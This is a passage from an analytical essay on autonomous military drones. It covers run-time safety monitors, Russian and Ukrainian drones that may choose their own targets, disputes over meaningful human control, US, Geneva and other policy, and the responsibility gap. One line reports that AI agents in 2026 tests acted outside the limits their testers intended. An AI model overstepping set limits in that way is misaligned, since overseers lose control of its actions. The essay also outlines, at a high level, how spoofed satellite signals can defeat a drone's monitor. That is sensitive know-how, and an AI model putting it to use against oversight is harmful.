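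A cautious margin makes the backup take over more often than necessary. If engineers assume that a strong tailwind could reduce braking to 3 metres per second squared, the backup has to take over at 175 metres, even on calm nights. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) describes existing designs as overly conservative and, in principle, still able to lead to violations. Its method uses machine learning to search for a better switching rule, and in trials on aircraft models it let the experimental controller fly more of the time while guaranteeing safety. Overly cautious margins matter for human authority because a commander who keeps losing tanks near the edge of the valley will be tempted to have somebody shrink the margin.

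### How the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are true. If engineers assumed braking of 5 metres per second squared and the wind reduces it to 3, the drone needs 60 metres more to stop than they allowed. The monitor also has to finish its calculation in time, and the motors have to respond.

A safety guarantee for each drone may not guarantee the safety of the fleet, because two drones could each brake and turn away from the fence correctly and still hit each other. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes a version of Simplex in which each machine in a group runs its own protection, and says that interactions between the machines make safety substantially harder to reason about.

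False position data is a more serious problem because the enemy can supply it. Suppose the enemy transmits counterfeit satellite signals that make a drone's calculated position 500 metres further west than its real one. The drone can then attack 500 metres past the valley's eastern edge while its log shows that it stayed inside, even though the monitor and backup worked as designed. In 2012, University of Texas researchers demonstrated the basic technique by sending false signals to a small helicopter drone, which dropped because it calculated that it was climbing.

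The army could have each drone compare its satellite position with its motion sensors and with what its camera sees, and stop attacking if they disagree. An enemy could then halt the attacks with a cheap transmitter. If satellite navigation is unusable, the drone has to find its position by matching the camera's view to stored photographs of the ground, which can be unreliable where fighting has changed the landscape. Enforcing a limit on area may then depend on a complicated skill rather than a simple measurement. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a 200-kilometre flight without an operator could turn a drone into a threat to civilians or its own side.

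People can also draw the fence in the wrong place. One wrong digit in the first decimal place of a latitude moves a corner of the fence by at least 11 kilometres. If planners had drawn a fence round the Revolutionary Guard compound in Minab from the outdated database entry, the school would have been inside it, and even perfect run-time assurance would not have kept the drones away from the school. A second person should therefore check the fence against a recent picture before anyone loads it.

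Other limits fail because the written rule leaves out something its author took for granted. In 2026 tests, AI agents acted outside the limits their testers had intended. A monitor can enforce only the limit written into it, so testers should spend some time looking for behaviour that obeys the written limit but would still horrify the commander.

### The V2U and other drones that may choose their targets

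When a weapon has no link to its operator, people can control it only through the limits they set before launch. Russia's V2U is the best-known drone that may work this way in combat. Most of the public information about it comes from Ukraine, which recovers the wreckage but also has reasons to stress the danger.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the key feature of Russia's V2U drone as its "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The service listed a mobile-phone modem that let an operator fly the drone remotely, and a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module. It assumed, but had not confirmed, that the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs.

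The hardware is the best-established part of this account because Ukraine has recovered and photographed the drones. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* concludes that a drone with this computer and camera could detect and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained its software well, but it was unclear what they had trained it to attack.

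The link seems to have disappeared later. Telegraf's *Угроза будущего* (2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, who said in September 2025 that he had come across a third captured V2U without a modem. If those drones had no other radio, nobody could have steered or stopped them in flight. That would put humans out of the loop, but it wouldn't show that the drones chose their own targets. A drone with a camera and no radio might be flying to a point its operator had marked on a map, comparing what it sees with a stored picture of one building, or searching a road for anything that looks like a lorry. The machine selects the target after launch only in the last case, and a list of parts isn't enough to tell which case applies.

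Calibre Defence relays an account by Beskrestnov that in May 2025 seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived towards cars and people in its market. If this is accurate, the drones may have been searching for something, though an operator could also have picked the market beforehand. A month later, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that such drones still needed guidance from an operator and generally some communication. The missing modems are evidence against the need for communication, but they don't show whether the drones need an operator's guidance.

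There is more detailed evidence about another Russian drone, the Molniya, one of which killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that, according to Ukrainian experts and officers, the operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where it chose its exact target, most likely propane tanks, by itself. It hit a wall on the way in. The officials said that the computer was unencrypted, so they could examine its code and see which targets it had learned to recognise, which would be much better evidence than a missing antenna.

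Outsiders have confirmed less. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks on the city, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. In November, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* still made the same distinction, stating as fact that Russian weapons can navigate without satellites and continue to a target after losing their link, but attributing to Ukrainian intelligence the claim that some search for and choose targets themselves.

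If the officials are right about Zaporizhzhia, the operators limited the drone to one attack on one type of object at one petrol station. Those limits were quite narrow, but they didn't protect anyone because the operators had aimed the drone at a civilian site in a city. Accurate target recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the target they chose.

Ukraine is moving in the same direction. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) quotes a weapons analyst who says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a "rough target area" more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto the Russian military targets they find. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight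 in a test around mid-2024. A rough target area is a much looser limit than one petrol station. Both armies also often use civilian vehicles near the front, which makes it hard to recognise which vehicles are military.

### Whether control before launch is enough

Many critics of such weapons demand "meaningful human control", a standard for how far people must govern a weapon's use of force. Its content remains in dispute. Wood argues that a weapon can meet the standard with nobody in or on the loop:

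1. People can control a weapon that they can't steer or stop after launch, such as an anti-tank mine, a long-range shell or a fire-and-forget missile.
2. They can rule out many outcomes beforehand through the weapon's hardware, the place and time of its use, and the targets it looks for.
3. A commander who knows the weapon's weaknesses and sets limits to match can foresee its effects well enough for the weapon to carry out the commander's will.
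4. A mistaken strike doesn't show that control was missing, because nearly every action carries some risk of an unwanted result.
5. A weapon outside the loop can therefore be under meaningful human control, and the lack of supervision alone is no reason to forbid it.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the view, associated with the Dutch government, that commanders exercise the necessary control when they plan an attack. They call this too permissive, particularly where civilians are present.

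They have a good answer to the comparison with shells. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody has chosen. A drone that searches a valley all night attacks targets the planner didn't know about, under conditions that may have changed since the attack was planned. Wood partly agrees, since he thinks precautions must increase with the distance and time between launch and impact, and he wants narrow limits on both. In the invented valley, the chance that a civilian vehicle arrives is below 1% during a five-minute attack and 55% during the whole night. The comparison with a shell is reasonable for the five-minute attack but hard to accept for the all-night search.

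There is more disagreement about whether a commander can foresee the weapon's effects. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that learned systems make strange mistakes that a person would easily notice, so they want a human to act as a fail-safe. Wood would reduce such mistakes by requiring several sensors to agree. This helps if the sensors fail for different reasons. But a bulldozer is metal, loud and heavy, so radar, sound and ground vibration sensors could all misidentify it as a tank. Wood recognises this problem and suggests adding a camera. He also rules out weapons that learn in the field, because people would lose ultimate control over them. Retraining between flights raises the same worry, though less strongly, because a commander who has learned the weaknesses of one version may set the wrong limits for the next.

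The fourth premise is easier to defend, but it proves less than it seems to. Wood says that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the rifle, but uses that control in a criminally negligent way. If so, an army could control a weapon and still use it indefensibly. Wood does require competence, and says he isn't making a positive case for autonomous weapons. But a commander who accepts his whole argument still has to show that the expected number of wrong strikes is acceptable.

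Amoroso and Tamburrini have two further objections that better sensors wouldn't remove. They fear that nobody would be criminally liable for a mistake, and they hold that only a moral agent may make decisions about life and death. Wood answers the second objection by arguing that the human makes the decision by launching the machine, which then only runs a process. This is persuasive when the commander has a particular column of tanks in mind. It is less persuasive for the crew of the damaged tank, because nobody has considered whether to kill men who may be surrendering.

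Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to choose each target by default, with or without suggestions from software, rather than rely on planning alone for control. They would permit weaker forms of control, such as approving or vetoing the machine's selection, only as exceptions that states had agreed on, so the invented army's action approval would need an exception. They would not allow a weapon to select and attack targets with no further human involvement.

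Wood's best reply is that people who defer to a machine's recommendations hand over their will to it, even if they formally make every decision, whereas a commander planning an autonomous attack has to think through the targets, the bystanders and what could go wrong. Research on automation bias gives him some support. A reviewer with 30 seconds per alert may well exercise less judgement than a commander who spent an afternoon on the limits. But the army can have the commander set the limits and also keep the reviewer, who may still notice the crew climbing out.

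Britain's Brimstone missile could search by radar for armoured vehicles inside an area that the crew had defined. The Royal Air Force found that mode incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so it had the missile modified to let a person mark the individual target with a laser.

Wood's argument seems right for small areas, short times and targets that resemble nothing civilian, such as warships far out at sea. A ban on all attacks without further human involvement looks too strict in those cases, because a supervisor would have little to add. Wood's argument fails for a drone that spends a night over farmland, largely by his own standard, because the commander can't foresee who will come down the road. Permitting only the first kind of use would be hard to enforce, because the same drone can do both, and an army under pressure can widen the limits in its orders without anyone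 outside knowing. Wood assumes throughout that the people deploying the weapon act in good faith. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would forbid some attacks that are harmless to civilians, but it gives a commander less room to stretch the limits.

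## What governments say human control requires

Governments have to decide in official texts how much control before launch is worth, a question on which Wood, Amoroso and Tamburrini disagree. Most have condensed their answer into a phrase. The United States uses "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners and many states ask for "meaningful human control", while Britain has preferred "context-appropriate human involvement". In Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) spent years on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, explains that phrase in some detail.

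| Standard | Must a person approve each strike? | What does it ask of the learned skill? | What limits must people set beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | No | Realistic tests and legal review, plus senior review for some autonomous weapons | A time frame and area that match the commander's intentions |
| Meaningful human control | Usually, though supporters disagree | Users can understand and predict what the weapon will do | Limits on time and area, usually on top of control during the attack |
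| Geneva draft of December 2025 | No, but a person must assess the legal obligations | Tests, and a review of changes that significantly affect targeting | Types of target, duration, area and number of engagements |
| British | Not always | Tests and legal review | Such limits can themselves count as the human involvement |

Suppose an army sends drones into a valley until dawn with no radio link, controlled by a model that has passed its tests. American policy would allow this if senior officials had approved the weapon, and the British position might allow it too. The Geneva draft would require the army to anticipate and limit the effects, and to ensure that the drones deactivate themselves if nobody could switch them off. Amoroso and Tamburrini's version of meaningful human control would forbid the mission.

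The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Heather Roff and Richard Moyes start from two judgements. The first is that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't in control. The second judgement sets a minimum quality for the person's involvement, which the loop labels don't. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male wouldn't meet that minimum. Under the American phrase, somebody would first have to decide whether 20 seconds was appropriate.

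Campaigners accept wording other than their own. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls for a ban on weapons that inherently lack either meaningful human control or the Geneva version of it, and considers the content of the standard more important than its name.

### What American policy asks of a human

Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of judgement. It doesn't require that judgement to come after the weapon has found a target. A commander who chooses the valley, the hours and the type of vehicle to target has exercised judgement over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's primer likewise interprets "appropriate levels of judgement" as requiring broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use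 the weapon, but not manual control of it.

The Directive also has a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets. This suggests that it does not require a human in the loop for every strike, since that requirement would rule out all the weapons the procedure covers.

In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS that the department maintains in the Directive that "a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the Directive if "the loop" means the decision on a single strike. It is accurate if the loop includes whoever launched the weapon, as in James Baker's definition, but every weapon would meet that definition.

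The official may have meant to describe practice rather than policy. Another Pentagon statement from that month, in the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". That may well have been true of the AI tools then in use. Patriot's automatic mode does fire without an operator's approval, but it follows written rules. The Pentagon can change its practice without changing the policy, and the targeting doctrine it revised in April says that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

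Both statements include a promise to keep a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions". The department decides which decisions are critical, so it could let software choose individual tanks as targets, with a person choosing only the valley to attack, without breaking the promise.

The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article on a forum of the US Military Academy at West Point, reads the policy more strictly, saying that commanders and operators must in practice be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. Its example is a naval operator in the Red Sea who has to authorise a munition's attack on a suspected hostile vessel. But that munition is semi-autonomous, so the example shows how the Navy might use such a weapon, not the minimum human control that the policy would accept.

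### The dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026, this gap between policy and public statements led to a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic sued after President Trump moved to bar Claude from the whole federal government and Hegseth tried to have the company classed as a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

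American policy doesn't require a human in the loop, so "any lawful use" could include a weapon that selects its own targets. With its condition on weapons, Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the government's own. If the policy had required a human in the loop, the condition would have restricted the Pentagon very little.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a government that chooses its weapons badly but not a supplier, and a commander doesn't want to find out mid-campaign that a company considers an operation a breach of contract. Anthropic's argument was partly about the skill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. A supplier knows things about its model that a buyer can't easily find out, so its refusal can work as a form of skill approval. But it would be a poor substitute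 for a public rule, because the next supplier may agree to what the first one refused.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon that, according to the Lieber Institute, refers to existing policy requirements for human control. Such a clause is only as strict as the policy it refers to. If the policy doesn't require human approval for a certain weapon, neither does the clause. If the Pentagon rewrites the policy, the clause's requirements may change too, unless the contract fixes the earlier version.

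### The order to rewrite the Directive

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the policy every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the memorandum reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. But according to AP, the memorandum also orders the department to adopt AI systems "that respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

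A yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on it can be out of date within six months. But each review is also a chance to loosen the rules, and a programme manager who dislikes a test requirement may find it easier to wait for the next edition than to comply.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. Gallego (2026) objects to the 90-day deadline and to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and asks six questions:

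1. How will the new text prevent autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing friendly fire?
2. Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to cost the United States its access to allied bases and airspace?
3. How is it balancing speed against manipulation by an enemy who wants the weapons to hit friendly troops or civilians?
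4. What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
5. Have allies been briefed about autonomous weapons on their territory, and how often?
6. Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm from these systems, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have dedicated staff for it?

The second question raises a danger that accuracy tests can easily fail to detect. An enemy who can fool a drone may gain more by making it hit a bus in an allied country than by making it miss its target, because the ally's government might then close its bases to American forces.

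At the start of his letter, Gallego asks about any revision that would curtail human judgement, but none of his six questions is about whether a person will approve each strike. He wanted answers by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after writing.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 text as a Pentagon official, is less worried about a revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. This is a good argument about friendly fire, since no commander wants a weapon that attacks their own troops. It is weaker for strikes on civilians' farm machinery, because the army may never learn of them.

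The 90 days ran out on 3 September. As of 2 December 2026, there was no public sign of a new directive, and Vincent's report of that date on the Pentagon's plans for its autonomous warfare command doesn't mention one. The department could have issued one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but until a new text appears, outsiders can hold the department only to the 2023 version.

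Congress may act first. As of June, the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require it to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill does not explain what that judgment would look like, so it would write the Pentagon's vague phrase into law without clarifying it. Still, a new edition of the Directive could no longer drop the phrase, and because the bill covers planning, it would reach software such as Maven, which recommends targets but may not count as a weapon system.

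### Britain, China and Russia

British policy openly accepts limits on a system's operation as a form of human control. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires context-appropriate human involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and says this could mean real-time supervision or control through limits on the system's operation. British officials also argue that control is spread over a weapon's whole life. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial, automatic transcript of the Geneva talks, the British delegate warns that focusing narrowly on one moment of responsibility would miss the governance around it.

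This suits learned skills because the people who label images and choose thresholds affect more strikes than any single operator. It also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else made the real decision. Many people handled the site in Minab in this way.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons sounds the strictest but may cover almost nothing. In working papers to the Geneva group in 2018 and 2022, China listed five features of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no human intervenes at any point in its task, nobody can stop it, it kills indiscriminately, and it evolves. By evolution China means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people expected. Few official definitions address online learning so directly. But the wording suggests that a weapon must have all five features to be banned. If so, the ban would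 not cover the drones in the valley, because their model is frozen, or a drone that learned in flight but had an off switch.

Russia opposes new binding rules. Like the United States, it argues that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters story that ThePrint published in March. In its Geneva papers, Russia accepts that people should control autonomous weapons but leaves the form of control to each state. It has also defined these weapons there as unmanned equipment "other than ordnance". A loitering munition such as the V2U, the drone that has caused the most concern, is arguably ordnance, so Russia could endorse a rule on autonomous weapons under its own definition and keep launching V2Us.

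### What the Geneva talks agreed

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any one party can block a text. It had until 2026 to agree on the elements of a possible new instrument.

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 is unusually concrete about learning. Under it, states should ensure that a system can't significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning", and should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The first provision would stop a drone from extending its own hours or search area. It might not stop one from gradually changing what it recognises as a tank, because the target named in the order would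 still be "armoured vehicles". The second provision would probably apply to version 8 if it classified many objects differently from version 7, and would apply more clearly than the Directive's test of whether the algorithms have changed. But both provisions use the word "should", and neither defines "significant".

Over the following months, states began to argue about the word "control". More than 70 states supported a binding standard that used it, according to the Lieber Institute. In March the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By the last session, which began on 31 August, the chair had reordered the wording to "control and human judgment".

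Israel's delegate explained in the United Nations transcript why the new word order mattered. The delegate said that "human judgement and control" suggests a person who keeps control while the weapon operates. With the words reversed, the judgement could come at the design stage or in mission planning, and the control could be a setting in the software. Greece accepted the change on the understanding that humans still exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that a reference to "direct or indirect" control would let human involvement become remote or procedural.

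Singapore objected to an Irish proposal that people should keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout a system's operation. It argued that an air defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat, which is too little time for anyone to intervene usefully. That is right about air defence, but it is no reason to drop the requirement for a drone that searches a valley for eight hours, since people then have plenty of time to change their minds.

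The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, took a position between the two. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It wanted autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature. A tank is always military, whereas a farmhouse is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. This distinction fits what a model can learn, because a model can be trained to recognise a tank by its shape, but a farmhouse looks much the same whether or not soldiers are using it.

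The delegates also disagreed about whether all the listed measures were required. The ICRC said they were, even if the details varied. Canada said the measures were not cumulative obligations and should depend on the context. Under Canada's reading, an army could limit the area and leave the duration open.

The report that the group adopted on 4 September affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). That is more than the United States had offered in March. But states including Russia and the United States insisted on cuts, and the final text no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts matter most for learned skills, because developers and testers make most of the decisions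 about a recogniser before any soldier sees it. If the model mistakes a harvester for a tank, nobody can tell which version made the error without traceability.

The report also contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that the description covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that is "capable" of identifying, selecting and lethally attacking a target without a human operator intervening. ICRC (2026) had called an earlier version of the description the foundation for the rest of the text.

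The word "capable" makes the Geneva definition broader than the American one. The Pentagon classes an Altius drone that could run a whole mission alone as semi-autonomous if its operators are meant to select the targets. Under the Geneva wording, the drone would probably be autonomous, whatever its operators usually do. Earlier drafts also required a system's components to be functionally integrated, which excluded a weather station that only supplies data to a missile battery. The looser phrase "operating together" could cover a network of sensors and software whose parts change from one attack to the next. EJIL: Talk! points out that states might then have to review the legality of equipment that is not itself a weapon. Such reviews would be an improvement in the case of targeting software.

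### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding treaty. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

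The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise that gives an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly.

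The mandate is a step forward, since the group's previous task was to write down elements and its new one is to write an instrument. But the group still works by consensus, so the states that weakened the September report can weaken the next one. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did with landmines in the 1990s. They would have wide support, since 163 states backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, but the countries whose armies are most likely to field the weapons would probably not join.

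### Nuclear launch and the understanding with China

Governments have been most definite about human control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft bill would forbid using AI to decide on a nuclear launch.

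On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and they signed no treaty or joint text. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner, but made no specific commitments on how to do so.

The understanding does not define human control or provide for inspections. It also does not cover conventional weapons, so it would not affect the drones in the valley. Its wording is narrower than that of the American pledge, which covers the actions that inform a decision as well as the decision itself. Suppose software that has learned to interpret satellite data reports 200 incoming missiles, and a president has ten minutes to respond. The president would make the decision, as the understanding requires,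 but could hardly check the evidence. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite warning of five American missiles and judged it false, partly because he knew, independently of the warning system, that a real attack would have been much larger.

Human control is easier to promise for nuclear launches than for anything else. A launch is a single decision that leaders have every reason to keep for themselves, and no army needs to make many such decisions quickly. Even so, the commitment isn't universal. Russia appears to have made no equally explicit pledge. An American-led declaration on military AI included such a commitment in February 2023, but the version that other states endorsed that November left it out.

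### Whether a standard should be vague

The United States defends the word "appropriate" on the grounds that no single threshold fits every weapon. The Lieber Institute says a loitering munition over a city would need more human input than a defensive counter-drone system under heavy attack. American delegates add that the law of war already requires human judgement in distinguishing civilians, weighing harm and taking precautions, and that fixed rules would put armies at a disadvantage against enemies who ignore those rules.

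The first point is sound, because a rule strict enough for the city would make the counter-drone gun useless, and a rule loose enough for the gun would allow almost anything over the city. Precise rules also encourage people to meet the wording but not the purpose. For example, an army could meet ARI's proposed five-second minimum with two reviewers for 200 drones.

Few governments hold that meaningful human control requires the "constant manual mode" that the Lieber Institute worries it could force on operators. The ICRC, which wants a binding treaty, said in Geneva that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon, and that the measures it prefers set no maximum area or duration.

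Nobody outside the army can show that it has broken a rule that requires only what is "appropriate". If the invented army gives its reviewers 30 seconds per alert and a critic says that this is too short, the army can reply that 30 seconds is appropriate to the threat. It would say the same about ten seconds. Courts gradually define similarly vague words, such as "reasonable" care in driving, by ruling on whether particular drivers were reasonable. But the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate, and it publishes neither the decisions nor the reasons.

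The Lieber Institute accepts much of this. It cites the reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza as evidence that flexible judgement can become a formality when there are many targets to review. It recommends minimum review protocols, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control of high-risk functions.

A standard could stay flexible and still be checkable if each army had to write down, for each weapon, what it considers appropriate. The invented army's entry might say that a reviewer handles at most 12 alerts an hour, that reviewers catch at least 80% of planted false targets, and that drones that lose their link attack only in the valley and for no more than an hour. A counter-drone gun would have a different entry. An inspector could then compare each entry with the logs. Armies would want to keep the numbers secret, and would have some reason to, but a military inspector general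 or a legislative committee could do the checking. An army could still choose bad numbers, but the person who approved them would be on record.

International inspection would be much harder, because a software update can make a drone that waits for an operator select its own targets without changing how it looks. This weakens precise treaty rules as well as vague ones. Limits on things that leave physical traces, such as how many drones an army launches or whether they carry a radio, would be easier to check after the fact.

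### Command instead of control

Some writers, including Kate Devitt in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), would replace "control" with "command". Devitt draws an analogy with the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would decide carefully before the battle what the machines may do in circumstances too fast, or too drawn out, for a person to follow, and would record those decisions.

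The word describes military life better than "control" does. A general has authority over a division without controlling any soldier's rifle. The word also puts the emphasis on the order, which a commander can improve, rather than on a button that an operator may have no time to press. The presidential memorandum's language about respecting the chain of command has a similar emphasis.

The analogy between commanding soldiers and commanding drones is weakest in how the order is received. A general can give soldiers a short order because they understand its purpose. They notice when the situation has changed, ask what to do, and must refuse an order that is clearly criminal. A drone ordered to attack armoured vehicles until dawn does none of this when a crew climbs out of a burning tank. If "command" means only that an officer gave the order, it requires less than "control", and governments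 will find it easy to promise. Command works among people because the officer knows what subordinates can do, hears back from them, and can withdraw the order. "Command" would have to include these conditions to require as much as "control". Without a radio link, the officer cannot hear back from the drone or withdraw the order, and a new model every 14 days makes it hard to know what the drone can do.

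## Who is responsible for what a learning machine does

A commander may have to answer for a drone even if they can't tell what its latest model will do. NATO's principles for military AI call for "clear human responsibility", according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion. Some philosophers have argued for two decades that nobody can fairly bear this responsibility when a machine learns.

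### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from how people assign blame for ordinary machines. An operator who follows the manual answers for what the machine does, and the manufacturer answers if the machine doesn't work as the manual describes. The manual gives the operator control by explaining what to expect. Matthias argues that learning breaks this arrangement:

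1. People can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if that person knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour in response to surroundings its maker never saw, so it will sometimes act in ways that nobody could foresee or control.
3. Nobody is therefore responsible for the harm that those actions cause.

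One of Matthias's examples is a Mars rover that records which kinds of terrain were easy to cross. If it later falls into a hole, the operator can say that no human command sent it there. The programmer can say that the program was sound and that the rover relied on data it had collected on Mars. Matthias considers such accidents unavoidable because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

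This argument fits online learning best. The invented army freezes its models, and a person releases each new version. But even a frozen model can behave in ways its testers did not expect, so part of the problem remains.

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. He considers whom to put on trial. The programmers may have warned the army about the system's limits, and they built it to make choices they couldn't predict. The officer who launched it didn't control its choice. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it can't suffer. Yet Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death, so he concludes that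 using such a weapon would be wrong.

He compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions that their commanders don't control them, but who don't understand enough to bear the blame.

Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are more like artillery, where the officer who orders the fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. A drone that mistakes a harvester for a tank has no purposes of its own, so it seems closer to a stray shell than to a child soldier. But Sparrow sees a version of the problem even when a human makes the final decision. If a pilot fires because AI software has marked an aircraft as hostile, someone must still be held responsible for the marking. Soldiers who rely on Maven's list of targets raise much the same problem.

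### Whether commanders can answer for what they can't predict

The best objection to Matthias's first premise is that armies already hold commanders responsible for people whose behaviour they can't predict. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by pointing to the chain of command. A captain can't predict what every soldier will do, but is responsible for how well the soldiers trained, what orders they received, and what happened after the first report of trouble.

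The law of command responsibility gives this objection only limited support. Under Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, commanders must try to prevent and punish their subordinates' violations. They are responsible if they knew of a violation, or had information that should have led them to expect it, and didn't take the steps they could. The law therefore still requires knowledge and control, as Matthias does, though it also holds commanders responsible for what they should have realised.

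An American military commission came close to dropping that requirement in 1945, when it sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' atrocities in the Philippines. Yamashita had argued that American attacks had cut him off from his troops. Critics have called the verdict unjust ever since, and later courts have generally required proof that a commander knew or had reason to know.

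The doctrine of command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has broken the law. A drone can't commit a crime, so a court can't simply treat it as the subordinate. The comparison between drones and soldiers works better as a moral guide, under which a commander is responsible for preparing and supervising the drones properly.

An update makes even that harder. A captain gets to know a platoon over months, and the soldiers' habits don't change overnight. This objection still holds after an update only if somebody tells the commander what has changed and the commander is free to refuse the new version.

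### Responsibility for fielding the system

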